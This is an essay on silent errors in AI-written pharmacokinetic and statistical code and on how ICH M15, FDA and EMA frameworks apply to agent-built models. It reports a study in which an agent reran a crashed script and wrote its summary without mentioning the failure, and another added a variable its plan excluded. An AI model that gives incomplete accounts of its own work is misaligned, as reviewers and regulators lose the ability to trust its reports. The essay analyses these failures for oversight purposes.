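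NONMEM has a shorthand for repeated doses that is easy to misread. A week of 100 mg once a day can fit on one row, with the dose in the column AMT, the interval of 24 hours in II and the number of *additional* doses in ADDL. The correct ADDL is 6, and an agent that enters 7 adds an eighth dose that the patient never took. For a blood sample two days after the last real dose, the model then predicts 0.22 mg/L instead of 0.02, and NONMEM will tend to raise its clearance estimate to fit the lower measured concentration. *NMcheckData function* documents an automatic check for NONMEM datasets that requires ADDL to be a non-negative integer and II to be present, but the wrong row passes both tests.

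### Writing the equations

In the running example, clearance is 5 × (WT/70)^0.75. An agent could easily write an exponent of 1, since doctors dose many drugs per kilogram. The two versions agree at 70 kg. At other weights, the clearance with an exponent of 1 is (WT/70)^0.25 times the original. The table gives the clearance under each exponent and the dose needed for an AUC of 20.

| Weight | Clearance, exponent 0.75 | Clearance, exponent 1 | Correct dose | Calculated dose | Error in dose |
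|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | 5.53 L/h | 5.71 L/h | 111 mg | 114 mg | +3% |
| 60 kg | 4.45 L/h | 4.29 L/h | 89 mg | 86 mg | −4% |
| 40 kg | 3.29 L/h | 2.86 L/h | 66 mg | 57 mg | −13% |
| 20 kg | 1.95 L/h | 1.43 L/h | 39 mg | 29 mg | −27% |
| 10 kg | 1.16 L/h | 0.71 L/h | 23 mg | 14 mg | −39% |

A real 10 kg child is about a year old, and organ maturation would change both clearances, but the exponent error would remain.

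Data from adults can barely distinguish the two exponents. Suppose 300 adults have weights spread evenly between 60 and 80 kg. The logarithm of weight then has a standard deviation of 0.083, and with 30% variability in clearance the standard error of the estimated exponent is at least

0.3 / (0.083 × √300) = 0.21.

The two exponents differ by only 0.25. On average, the correct one would lower the OFV by about 1.4 points, well short of 3.84. A modeler would need roughly 840 such adults to separate them by two standard errors, so plots of the adult data will look fine with either exponent.

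A model also runs without a warning if it mistakenly uses the baseline value of a covariate that changes during the trial. A dataset may contain creatinine clearance on the day of each sample in one column and the value at the start of the trial in another. Suppose the drug's clearance is proportional to kidney function, and one patient's creatinine clearance falls from 90 to 45 mL/min during the trial. The drug's clearance drops from 5 to 2.5 L/h and the AUC of each dose doubles from 20 to 40, but a model that uses the baseline column still predicts 20. With many such patients, NONMEM attributes the extra exposure to random variability and underestimates the effect of kidney function. Any dose reduction calculated from the model will then be too small.

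Some wrong equations fit exactly as well as the right one. Swapping the absorption and elimination rates, for instance, can reproduce the same curve.

### Setting up the estimation or simulation

In the running example, clearance varies between patients with a standard deviation ω of 0.3 on the log scale. NONMEM's $OMEGA block takes the variance, 0.09, by default. ICON, which publishes NONMEM, states in its help pages that $OMEGA values are initial estimates of variance, and the nmusers reference pages add that the user must request a standard deviation explicitly. Monolix uses standard deviations, so OpenPKPD's *Migrating from Monolix* tells users to square the value when moving a model to NONMEM. If an agent copies 0.3 into $OMEGA without squaring it, the control stream is still syntactically valid.

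During estimation this is usually harmless, because NONMEM treats 0.3 as a starting value and moves away from it. In a simulation, or if the modeler has fixed the value, NONMEM uses it as it stands. The standard deviation becomes √0.3 = 0.548, and the coefficient of variation, the spread as a percentage of the mean, rises from

√(e^0.09 − 1) = 31% to √(e^0.3 − 1) = 59%.

In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The 95th-percentile AUC, relative to the median, therefore goes from

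e^(1.645 × 0.3) = 1.64 to e^(1.645 × 0.548) = 2.46,

or from 33 to 49 mg·h/L. If the drug became toxic above 40, the correct simulation would put 1% of patients over the limit and the wrong one 10%. The company might give up on a good dose. The median stays at 20 in both, so a plot of the typical patient would not change at all.

The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Copying a variance of 0.09 from NONMEM into Monolix, which expects a standard deviation, gives a variability of 9% instead of 30%. The simulated 95th percentile is then only 1.16 times the median, and almost no simulated patients exceed the toxic limit.

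### Reporting the results

A correct fit can still produce misleading diagnostic plots. The $ERROR block usually contains a quantity called W, which scales the residuals for these plots. Simon and von Fabeck fitted one model to 6,000 simulated concentrations under two common definitions of W. The OFV and the estimates were identical, but the standard deviation of the individual residuals, which should be close to 1, was 0.93 with one definition and 0.27 with the other. With the second definition, the plot appears to show a much tighter fit, and a rule that flags every residual beyond 2 would miss observations up to about 7 true standard deviations from their predictions. This could mislead an agent as well as a person, since PKGPT and APOD both use residuals to decide how to revise a model.

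Published tables are similarly ambiguous, because some modelers convert a variance into a percentage with √(e^ω² − 1) and others use ω. *Clarity in Reporting Parameter Variance Needed to Improve Use of Published Models* tested what happens when someone simulating a published model guesses the wrong formula. At a variance of 0.1 the simulated variability was off by less than 1%, but at 1.25 it was off by 46%. An agent that rebuilds a model from a paper also has to guess the formula.

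### Twenty-seven runs on one set of eye data

Wu, Fu and colleagues followed one agent through most of these stages in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (September 2026). They used public data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The reference was the R script and results of an earlier analysis of these data, published by some of the same researchers.

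Wu and colleagues tested the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three modes. Chat cannot run scripts by itself, Code runs them on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom to choose its own approach. The researchers ran each of three tasks three times in each mode, for 27 runs in all. In nine runs, the agent only proposed research questions, which the graders rated as important but moderately novel. In another nine, it received the aims of the study, wrote a statistical analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it received a finished plan to carry out.

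The first outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The reference analysis included 5,978 eyes and used a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event. The hazard ratio for starting vision was 1.434, meaning that an eye that could read five more letters at the start reached 70 letters at a 43% higher rate.

| Run | Eyes, aims only | Hazard ratio, aims only | Eyes, plan supplied | Hazard ratio, plan supplied |
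|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat 1 | 5,794 | crashed | 5,978 | 1.260 |
| Chat 2 | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter | 5,978 | 1.219 |
| Chat 3 | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter | 5,978 | about 1.430 |
| Code 1 | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter | 5,978 | 1.264 |
| Code 2 | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter | 5,978 | 1.436 |
| Code 3 | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter | 5,978 | about 1.430 |
| Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.427 | 5,978 | 1.433 |
| Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 | 5,809 | 1.261 |
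| Cowork 3 | 5,794 | 1.427 | no output | no output |

All six Chat and Code runs that started from the aims, and one Cowork run, dropped the same 184 eyes. Their code used a strict inequality, which excludes eyes exactly at a limit, while the reference script includes them. A reader would have had no reason to suspect an error from the results, because only 3% of the eyes were missing and the median time to reach 70 letters stayed at about 2.03 years. In separate sessions, Claude could recall the published count of 5,978, but the runs still made the error.

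A good plan did not guarantee good code. Chat 1 wrote the most precise plan, which called for entering starting vision as a continuous variable in steps of five letters. Its script entered vision as categories instead and crashed. The agent then repaired the script, ran it again and wrote its summary from the second run without mentioning the first. In a submission, the report would no longer match the script that supposedly produced it. Cowork 2 wrote the most detailed plan, which excluded the number of injections from the Cox model, but then included that variable anyway. Cowork 1 had the vaguest plan but selected the correct eyes. Nine runs are too few to show that plan quality and code quality are unrelated, but they do show that a reviewer cannot approve the code by reading the plan.

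Supplying a finished plan fixed the boundary in seven of the eight completed runs. (The paper's text counts all eight, but its table gives 5,809 eyes for Cowork 2.) The plan also said to leave the injection count out of the model and explained why, but all eight runs included it. None of them properly treated it as a number that changes over time, which is the same fault as freezing a covariate at baseline. In four runs this hardly affected the hazard ratio for starting vision. In the other four, the ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, so the apparent benefit of five extra letters shrank from 43% to about 25%. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models are better at including what a plan describes than at leaving out what it deliberately omits.

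Cowork 2 made another error when it had the finished plan. It used Python instead of R and cut each eye's follow-up into too many intervals, giving 83,088 rows where the reference had 35,949. The concordance, the proportion of pairs in which the model correctly predicts which eye reaches the goal first, rose from 0.749 to 0.867. A reader would take the increase as a sign of a better model. In the same run, Cowork 2 reversed another finding, reporting that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. In its summary, it called this result paradoxical and offered an explanation.

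The summaries were mostly faithful to the output. Wu and colleagues rated 8 of the 17 fully satisfactory, 7 as having minor problems and 2 as seriously flawed. One of the seriously flawed summaries declared one drug superior for the first outcome, where the published analysis had found no difference. The hazard ratios in the table are correct, but they are given per letter. A ratio of 1.075 per letter equals 1.44 per five letters, so a doctor who assumed the usual five-letter step would think the effect was far smaller.

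The study used one cleaned dataset and one language model, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Those will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be just as likely to run without a warning.

### Why repeating the run does not expose the error

Repeating an analysis reveals errors that vary between runs. The three PKGPT runs on tobramycin gave different numbers of compartments, which is a clear warning. In the eye study, hazard ratios ranged from 1.22 to 1.44 under a single plan, so a careful user would also have known that something was wrong, though not what.

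Repeating the analysis does not help when the runs share the same mistake. Of the nine runs that started from the aims, seven selected 5,794 eyes, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong number. If each run had been equally likely to use a strict or a non-strict inequality, the probability that all six Chat and Code runs would use the strict one was 1 in 64. The agent evidently tended to use the strict inequality, and starting new sessions with the same model does not remove that tendency. The aims also contributed to the error because they did not specify how to handle eyes exactly at the limit.

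Kwack and colleagues propose a majority vote across PKGPT runs to choose a model's structure. That would reduce random variation, but they point out that language models may favor structures that appear often in their training text. Lowering the temperature would not remove such a preference.

Switching to another company's language model is better, but it does not guarantee independence either. In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write code for four prediction tasks in pregnancy research. On two tasks, the programs written by OpenAI's 4o and DeepSeek-R1 produced identical predictions. On the other two, the programs written by the three best models produced identical predictions. Identical predictions are not errors, but they show how alike the programs can be, and similar programs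 can contain the same mistake, a common-cause error.

### Human mistakes and agent mistakes

Most of the errors above would be familiar to anyone who has reviewed code written by people. In *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, Tiwari and colleagues tried to reproduce published mathematical models of biological systems. They found wrong signs, missing terms, 0.01 printed for 0.001, and nmol/L given as µmol/L. *Making PBPK models more reproducible in practice* reports that, of the 455 models they tried, 49% did not reproduce directly and 37% did not reproduce even with corrections. Some of the errors may have been only in the printed papers, not in the original code.

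Agents and people can also make the same mistake. The published R script for the eye data treated a patient's two eyes as independent, and so did the agents, which never saw the script. None of the agents checked the assumptions of the Cox model until Wu and colleagues told them to. They then ran the checks in 17 of 18 runs.

Simon and von Fabeck's paper seems to contain another human example. They simulated one dataset with a volume of 50 L, but NONMEM estimated 34.8 L. With 500 patients, chance should move the typical volume by only 1 or 2%. They attribute a similar gap in the residual error to the particular dataset or the way they wrote the model, but do not comment on the volume. Such a large gap in volume suggests that the simulation code and the fitting code described different models.

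Other errors in the eye study seem less typical of human statisticians. A statistician might forget to mention a rerun, but one who had just written a plan that excluded a variable, with the reason, would be unlikely to add it to the model minutes later.

Comparing how often people and agents go wrong is harder, because hardly anyone has counted human errors on the same tasks. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* cites a political science journal's review of the code behind 24 papers. Only four ran easily without error, and 58% gave results that differed from the published ones. KramaBench, one of the benchmarks that Yan and colleagues used, comes closest to a direct comparison because it also has scores from human experts. The experts scored 0.77 out of 1 overall, DS-STAR between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on its language model, and Yan and colleagues'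 system up to 0.74. On the biomedical tasks, the experts scored 1.00, and no agent scored above 0.67 when it had to find the right files itself.

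## What regulators require before they rely on a model

A regulator can't tell from a submission how many silent errors the code contains, but it can ask for more evidence where an error would do more harm. Regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and other regions have agreed on a common way to do this for models through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug-industry associations write shared guidelines. They adopted the resulting guideline, ICH M15, on 29 January 2026. FDA issued it as final guidance on 3 June, and EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect in the EU on 23 July. In its notice announcing the guidance, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), FDA says that the guidance is not binding and that a company may take another approach if it satisfies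 the law.

M15 covers many kinds of models, including population models and models that use machine learning. It does not mention AI as the author of a model's code, but a population model that an agent wrote is still a population model, so M15 applies to it in full.

### How ICH rates a model

Under M15, the sponsor fills in an assessment table for each question that modeling is meant to answer. The table starts with the question of interest, such as what dose a 10 kg child needs. Next comes the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question, including the data behind the model and any other evidence that will inform the answer.

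The sponsor then gives four ratings, each low, medium or high, and justifies every one:

- Model influence is the weight of the model's results compared with the other evidence. If the model is the only source, its influence is high.
- The consequence of a wrong decision is the harm that could follow, such as side effects or a treatment that fails. The rating takes in how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to follow from a wrong decision.
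- Model risk combines influence and consequence. If both are low, the risk is low, and if both are high, it is high. When they differ, the higher of the two may decide the rating.
- Model impact is how far the approach departs from what regulators normally expect. A new method can have a high impact even when little depends on the answer.

Finally, the sponsor sets technical criteria that the model and its results must meet for this question. The higher the model risk, the more demanding the evaluation should be.

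M15's risk rating does not account for how likely the code is to be wrong. The likelihood in its consequence rating is the chance that a decision that is wrong for any reason harms someone. Finnemeyer and Phares, the statistical programmers who grade trial datasets, do count the likelihood of a programming mistake. Under M15, a sponsor who expects more mistakes from an agent than from an experienced modeler would give their models the same risk rating and would have to account for the difference when checking them.

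ICH adapted parts of this framework from V&V 40, a standard for computational models of medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. FDA drew on the same standard for its draft guidance on AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). FDA notes there that ASME wrote V&V 40 for physics-based models, and that the guidance borrows only the high-level ideas of the question of interest, the context of use and model risk. The difference matters for pharmacometrics because an engineer who simulates the stress on an implant takes most of the equations from physics, whereas a pharmacometrician has to choose them, and an agent may now make that choice.

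### Verification and validation

ICH divides model evaluation, the work of showing that a model is good enough, into verification, validation and applicability assessment. Verification aims to ensure that "user-generated codes for processing the data and conducting the analysis are error-free", that the equations correctly express the model's assumptions, that the code correctly implements those equations, and that the calculations are accurate.

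Validation and applicability assessment together aim "to assess the model performance and robustness". Validation compares the model as a whole with the data and with what scientists already know. Applicability assessment evaluates whether the data and the model are good enough "for each intended use".

The exponent on body weight can cause a model to fail verification, validation or the applicability assessment. If the plan specifies 0.75 but the code uses 1, the code fails verification. If the code uses 0.75 as planned but the drug's clearance follows a different exponent, the model fails validation. If the exponent describes adults well but there is no evidence that it holds for infants, the model may pass validation in adults and still fail the applicability assessment.

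### A dose for a 10 kg child

Suppose the drug in the running example prevents epileptic seizures. A company has data from 300 adults weighing 60 to 80 kg, and no child has taken the drug. The company wants the label to include a dose for children who weigh 10 kg, and an agent has written the population model. The calculations again leave out organ maturation. The company could fill in the table as follows.

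| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question of interest | What single dose gives a 10 kg child the adult exposure, an AUC of 20 mg·h/L? |
| Context of use | An agent wrote a population model, and NONMEM fitted it to data from 300 adults. The model scales clearance to 10 kg with an exponent of 0.75, fixed from published knowledge. The simulated dose goes into the label. Adult trials show that an AUC of 20 prevents seizures. |
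| Model influence | High. No other source gives a dose for children. |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High. Too little drug leaves a child with seizures, and the drug becomes toxic above an AUC of 40. |
| Model risk | High, because influence and consequence are both high. |
| Model impact | High. Matching adult exposure is an established way to choose a child's dose, but here nobody has measured the drug in a child. |
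| Technical criteria | The exponent in the code matches the plan. The typical child's AUC stays between 16 and 25 for every plausible exponent. |
| Appropriateness of the approach | Seizures respond to the same concentrations in children and adults, and researchers have studied how clearance changes with body size. |
| Evaluation of the model and its results | A dose of 23 mg gives an AUC of 19.8. The AUC stays within the range if the true exponent is between 0.64 and 0.87. The adult data cannot show that it is. |
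| Outcome of the assessment | The team does not yet accept the result as evidence for the label and requests blood samples from children. |

The sponsor fills in the table down to the appropriateness row while planning the work and adds the last two rows before submission. The last row contains the sponsor's own conclusion, written before any regulator has reviewed the model.

The ratings are easy to defend, except perhaps model impact, which another team might call medium. The range of 16 to 25 in the technical criteria is 80% to 125% of the adult exposure. With a standard error of at least 0.21 from these adults, an exponent estimate of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 1.16. Across that interval, a 23 mg dose could give the typical child an AUC from 9 to 44. The adult data alone therefore cannot satisfy the criterion, so the sponsor has to justify the exponent from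 outside knowledge or collect data from children.

A wrong program could also meet a badly chosen criterion. If the agent wrote an exponent of 1, the code would recommend 14 mg and simulate the intended AUC of 20 for the typical child. If the sponsor then varied the exponent by 0.1 in each direction, the simulated AUC would go from 16.1 to 23.8, which is still inside the range. A real child on that dose would have an AUC of about 12. Checking the simulated AUC against the range can't reveal the error because the same wrong code calculates both the dose and the exposure. The criteria in the table therefore begin by comparing the exponent in the code with the plan.

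Blood samples from a few children would help far more than data from more adults. If clearance varies by 30% between children, 12 children weighing about 10 kg are enough to estimate typical clearance to within roughly 17%, provided each child gives enough samples. Their predicted clearance is 1.16 L/h with an exponent of 0.75 and 0.71 L/h with an exponent of 1, a difference of more than five standard errors. The samples would also lower the model's influence, because the dose would no longer depend on the model alone.

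### The same code for an internal study plan

Now suppose the company uses the same control stream only to decide when to take blood in that study of children. Doctors have chosen a cautious starting dose of 15 mg on other grounds. The company also knows which sampling times worked for similar drugs, and it will revise the schedule after the first few children.

| Item | Dose in the label | Sampling times for an internal study |
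|---|---|---|
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | Low |
| Model risk | High | Low |
| Model impact | High | Low |

The wrong exponent would still waste blood and money, but no child would get a wrong dose. If the volume of distribution is proportional to weight, it is 7.1 L in a 10 kg child, and the model with an exponent of 1 predicts a concentration of 0.39 mg/L 18 hours after the dose. The correct model predicts 0.13 mg/L, which is below the assay limit of 0.25 mg/L. The company would take an 18-hour sample that the laboratory couldn't measure, and it would discover the mistake in the first few children.

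ICH states that model risk depends on the question the model is used to answer, not on the model alone. A light check is reasonable when the code is used for a sampling plan, but it is not enough when someone later uses the same code to calculate a dose for the label. ICH recommends a separate table for each question. An agent can produce a working model in under an hour, so companies will probably have many models that were written for planning and could later be used for more serious questions.

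A small change in the internal use could also raise the ratings. If the simulation were used to choose the starting dose as well as the sampling times, a wrong exponent could put a child at risk, so the consequence would no longer be low. If the company had no experience with similar drugs, the model's influence on the sampling times would be high. In that case, ICH leaves the sponsor to argue whether high influence on a low-consequence decision makes the risk low, medium or high.

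### The plan, the report and the files

ICH recommends that the sponsor write a model analysis plan before seeing the data or before running the analysis, depending on the context. The plan sets out the objectives, data, methods, technical criteria, and how the sponsor will evaluate the model. In the model analysis report, the sponsor presents the results, justifies every departure from the plan, and attaches the plan as an appendix.

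Planning is harder when an agent searches for the model structure, because the structure is unknown when the plan is written. The sponsor can still specify in advance which structures the agent may try, which statistic decides between them, how many rounds it may run, which language model and version it uses, and what happens if repeated runs give different results. If the plan omits these details, a company could run PKGPT three times and submit the run it liked best without having to report a departure from the plan.

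The report must also describe the software platforms and how the model was developed, including the sequence of steps. M15 does not explicitly require disclosure that a language model wrote the code. However, a description that omitted this would be hard to call complete, because part of validation is assessing whether "the approach to model development" is adequate.

Under ICH guidance, the sponsor should submit the data, scripts, definition files and any other relevant electronic files, or keep them available for review. For a population analysis, examples include the base model, the final model and the code that built the dataset. The sponsor must also document the verification of key code, equations and calculations, and keep that record available to regulators.

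It is less clear whether the relevant files include the agent's prompts, its log and the models it rejected. The log should be included, because a regulator with only the final script could not have seen that one agent in the eye study had rewritten its code after a crash.

### Did the user write the code?

Verification applies to "user-generated code", which ICH defines as "Instructions written by the user of a programming language or software." Taken literally, this definition excludes a control stream that an agent wrote from a pharmacologist's one-sentence request. It would cover the request itself, which is an instruction the pharmacologist wrote to software, but a regulator would learn almost nothing about the model from checking that sentence for errors.

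The term's purpose supports reading it more broadly. M15 separates the code for a particular analysis from the software that runs it. The sponsor verifies its own code, and for programs such as NONMEM it needs a valid computerized system and documentation of software testing. An agent's control stream is written for only one analysis, and no vendor has tested it. It therefore belongs with code that a person typed, and the company that runs it is the user for the purposes of verification.

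If a sponsor took "user-generated codes" in the definition of verification literally, and so excluded code written by AI, most of its duties would remain. The equations must still be correct and the calculations accurate, whoever wrote them, so an exponent of 1 in place of 0.75 would still fail verification. ICH's examples of files to share include the base and final models and the dataset code, regardless of who wrote them. The gap would be mainly in data preparation. If an agent's script read µmol/L as mg/L, the requirement for correct equations would not cover the error, because the script contains no equation that reflects a model assumption. A regulator could still object that the script's calculations are inaccurate, or point to the quality assurance that ICH expects for data management, but the sponsor's clearest duty to check the script would be gone.

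Taken literally, "written by the user" would exclude a control stream written by an agent. The natural alternative is to treat the control stream as the output of the agent, which is software. This would be harder for the sponsor, because ICH expects modeling software to be reliable, reproducible and traceable. PKGPT's three runs on the warfarin data gave very different fits, so a sponsor would have trouble showing that the agent is reproducible. A sponsor is better off accepting the agent's code as its own and verifying it. ICH could settle this by replacing "written by the user" with wording that covers any code specific to the analysis.

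### FDA's seven steps for AI models

In its draft guidance on AI, FDA proposes seven steps for establishing the credibility of the AI model itself, meaning justified trust in how the model performs in a particular context of use.

FDA illustrates the first three steps with a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in the clinic for 24 hours after the dose, and the sponsor now wants to use an AI model to identify participants who can safely go home. Step 1 is to define the question of interest, in this case which participants need no inpatient monitoring. Step 2 is to define the context of use. The model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and the sponsor uses that prediction alone to decide who goes home. Step 3 is to assess the model risk, which is high because the model's influence on the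 decision and the possible harm from a wrong decision are both high.

FDA's other example is an AI system that checks images of vials to see whether each contains enough drug. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the AI's influence is low, and FDA rates the risk as medium. Under M15, a sponsor with the same two ratings could rate the risk as medium or high, depending on its justification.

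In Step 4, the sponsor writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility, in as much detail as the risk calls for. In it, the sponsor describes the AI model's inputs, outputs and architecture, the data used to train it, and its performance on independent test data, with confidence intervals. If a person works with the AI, the evaluation should cover the two as a team. The plan should also describe how the sponsor verifies code, including how it confirms that user-generated code is error-free.

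Step 5 is to carry out the plan, and step 6 is to document the results and any departures from the plan. In step 7, the sponsor or FDA decides whether the AI model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the sponsor can bring in other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously or use more training data, add controls, change the modeling approach, or revise or abandon the use.

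Step 4 is hard to apply when a pharmacologist uses Claude or Gemini. FDA asks for the dataset used to train any pre-trained model, but the developers of these systems do not publish theirs in full. Independent test data are also hard to guarantee. PKGPT's test data on warfarin and theophylline are public, so the language model's training data may have included them or published analyses of them. The comparisons of PKGPT and APOD with other methods tested the agents alone, not how well a pharmacologist and an agent work together. However, FDA qualifies these requests with "as applicable", and a sponsor could offer tests such as APOD's on simulated data, where the true model is known.

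### Does the draft cover an agent that writes code?

FDA excludes AI that companies use for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows or drafting a submission, if these uses "do not impact patient safety, drug quality, or the reliability of results" from a study. It is debatable whether this exclusion covers an agent that writes a control stream.

The argument for excluding the agent from regulators' assessment is that it is a drafting aid, so they need to assess only the code. NONMEM still estimates the parameters, from a text file that anyone can open.

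FDA's reasons for treating AI as a special case also apply much less to AI-written pharmacometric models. The agency worries that training data can introduce bias, that people may struggle to understand how an AI model reaches its conclusions, that the uncertainty of its output is hard to quantify, and that its performance may change as new data arrive. The equations in a control stream are visible, and they stay the same once it is finished. NONMEM can usually supply standard errors for the estimates, though they don't reflect the chance that the agent chose the wrong model. Bias remains a concern because the language model may favor familiar structures.

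One argument for including the agent is that the exclusion does not cover uses of AI that affect the reliability of results. An agent can affect reliability, as one did in the eye study by dropping eligible eyes. For irinotecan, the earlier version of APOD chose a different number of compartments when the prompt named the drug. Such a choice changes the simulated concentrations, so it is hard to describe as drafting. FDA also lists predictive modeling for clinical pharmacokinetics among the uses of AI that can produce information for regulatory decisions.

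Much of the disagreement is about how well people can check the code. If reviewers miss some errors, a less reliable agent will pass more of them on to the regulator, so its error rate is relevant evidence. Treating the agent as a drafting aid whose reliability regulators can ignore therefore assumes that reviewers find nearly every error.

Whether a sponsor needs to evaluate the agent itself can sensibly depend on how much the specification leaves open. If a plan describes a one-compartment model with an exponent of 0.75 and the agent translates it into NONMEM code, the agent is mostly transcribing, and a reviewer can compare the code with the plan line by line. If the agent selects the structure, the covariates or the patients, its choices are part of the analysis, and the sponsor should be able to show how well it makes them. FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early. M15 applies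 to the population model in either case.

### EMA's reflection paper and the joint principles

EMA set out its position earlier, in its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024). The paper uses "high patient risk" for AI systems that affect patient safety and "high regulatory impact" for those that substantially affect a regulatory decision. Both labels would apply if an agent chose the model behind the 10 kg child's dose. EMA holds the sponsor responsible for ensuring that all algorithms, models, datasets and data processing are fit for purpose.

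EMA is strictest about late-stage trials. When a company uses AI to transform, analyze or interpret trial data, EMA counts the AI as part of the statistical analysis. The statistical analysis plan must then describe the data processing in detail and specify a set of models that the company has frozen and documented, or that EMA has qualified for the purpose. Once someone opens the dataset, any change that the plan did not provide for makes the analysis post hoc, and EMA will not accept it as confirmatory evidence.

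A company could have an agent write and test the analysis scripts on made-up data before the trial ends, and then freeze those scripts in the plan. The scripts would run unchanged after unblinding, without the agent. If the agent instead worked on the unblinded data and repaired its own script after a crash, as one did in the eye study, the trial could lose its confirmatory status because of the repair.

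EMA may also ask for an AI model's full architecture, development logs and training data if the use is high-risk or high-impact and EMA has not qualified the method. A company that rents access to a commercial language model can't supply these. It could instead run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and freeze the exact version, but the developer may still not disclose the training data. The company therefore has good reason to freeze the AI-written code and base its case on that code.

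EMA lets companies use language models, under close human supervision, to draft product information, the official text for doctors and patients. Because such models are prone to "plausible but erroneous or incomplete output", the company must check that all the text is correct before submitting it. For trial analysis, EMA wants control over the AI model as well as checks on its output. Analysis code written by an agent has something in common with both uses, and the reflection paper does not settle which approach applies.

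The two agencies jointly published the *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* on 14 January 2026. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the ten high-level principles cover AI that generates or analyzes evidence, from laboratory studies to manufacturing and the period after approval. An agent that fits a population model to trial data seems to fall within that description. The agencies intend the principles as a foundation for later guidance and standards. They are not formal guidance themselves, so they don't resolve the question of scope in FDA's draft.

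### Where FDA's draft stands in December 2026

FDA had not finalized its January 2025 draft guidance on AI credibility by early December 2026. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists the year's drug guidances up to 20 October, and it includes the final M15 but no final guidance on AI credibility. Companies therefore have a final framework for the population model, but the framework for the AI that may have written it is still a draft.

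The draft's origins also limit how well it fits coding agents. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports that the draft drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, before anyone had published the agents that now build population models. Leadership changes may have slowed the work since. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority.

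On 16 November 2026, FDA began using "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" in new public documents because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to do so. The term covers the same technology and does not mean that a system is especially capable. Earlier guidance remains in effect as written, and the order creates no new requirements for sponsors. FDA (2026) now describes a regulatory framework for SI as a key priority.

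In July, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that FDA's drug center had expanded its plans for the year to include a guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. It could apply to the agent as a computer system, a matter that M15 covers only briefly.

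## Validating software when each script is newly generated

M15 deals mainly with the model. Other rules cover the computer systems used to build it, and they suit software that people install, test and then use for years. But an AI agent writes a new program for every analysis, sometimes several in an hour. A company that uses an agent has to work out which parts of its software it can validate once and which it has to check every time.

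### What software validation involves

Suppose a company installs NONMEM on a new server. The team first states the intended use, which is to fit population models for regulatory submissions. It then writes testable requirements. For example, NONMEM should predict 1.55 mg/L at 2.56 hours for a 100 mg dose when the parameters of the running example are fixed at their known values. The team runs the tests, files the results and releases the system for use.

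How much to test depends on the risk. The program that calculates a trial's main result needs far more testing than one that adds page numbers to the tables. After release, the software is under change control, so before anyone upgrades NONMEM or the compiler it relies on, someone has to judge what the upgrade could affect and repeat the relevant tests. The computer also keeps an audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each record and when.

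### Rules for clinical analysis

The basic US rule, 21 CFR Part 11, sets out when FDA will trust electronic records as much as paper ones (current text in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997). It covers electronic records that other FDA rules require and those that companies submit under the main drug laws, such as a control stream in a drug application. Companies must validate the systems they use to create or change these records, to ensure "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance". They must also keep time-stamped audit trails, and changes must not hide what was recorded before.

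Read literally, Part 11 would require a company to validate an agent that writes control streams, because the agent creates electronic records. It would also require the company to validate the text editor in which a modeler types one by hand. FDA applies the regulation more narrowly. Its *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) restates a 2003 policy of enforcement discretion, under which the agency does not intend to fully enforce certain requirements, including some on validation and audit trails. It recommends that companies decide how much to validate based on the system's intended use, the importance of the records, and the system's potential to affect participants or the reliability of the results. An agent that chooses equations has far more potential to affect the results than a text editor does.

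The international guideline on good clinical practice usefully separates the validation of computerised systems from statistical programming. Most of the current text, in EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), took effect in the EU in July 2025. Validation includes requirements, tests before use and control of later changes. The section on statistical programming calls for documented quality control of the programs and the analysis. Under that section, the sponsor should also define in advance which participants each analysis includes, justify any change of plan after unblinding, and be able to trace every transformation of the data.

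An agent's script for one trial falls under statistical programming, just like a script a person wrote. If the company saves the script and reuses it in later trials, it starts to become a system that needs validation. Finnemeyer and Phares report that programmers have not considered general software validation worth the effort for study-specific programs. Agents weaken that argument because they can write tests as easily as code. But an agent that has misread the plan may repeat the misreading in its tests.

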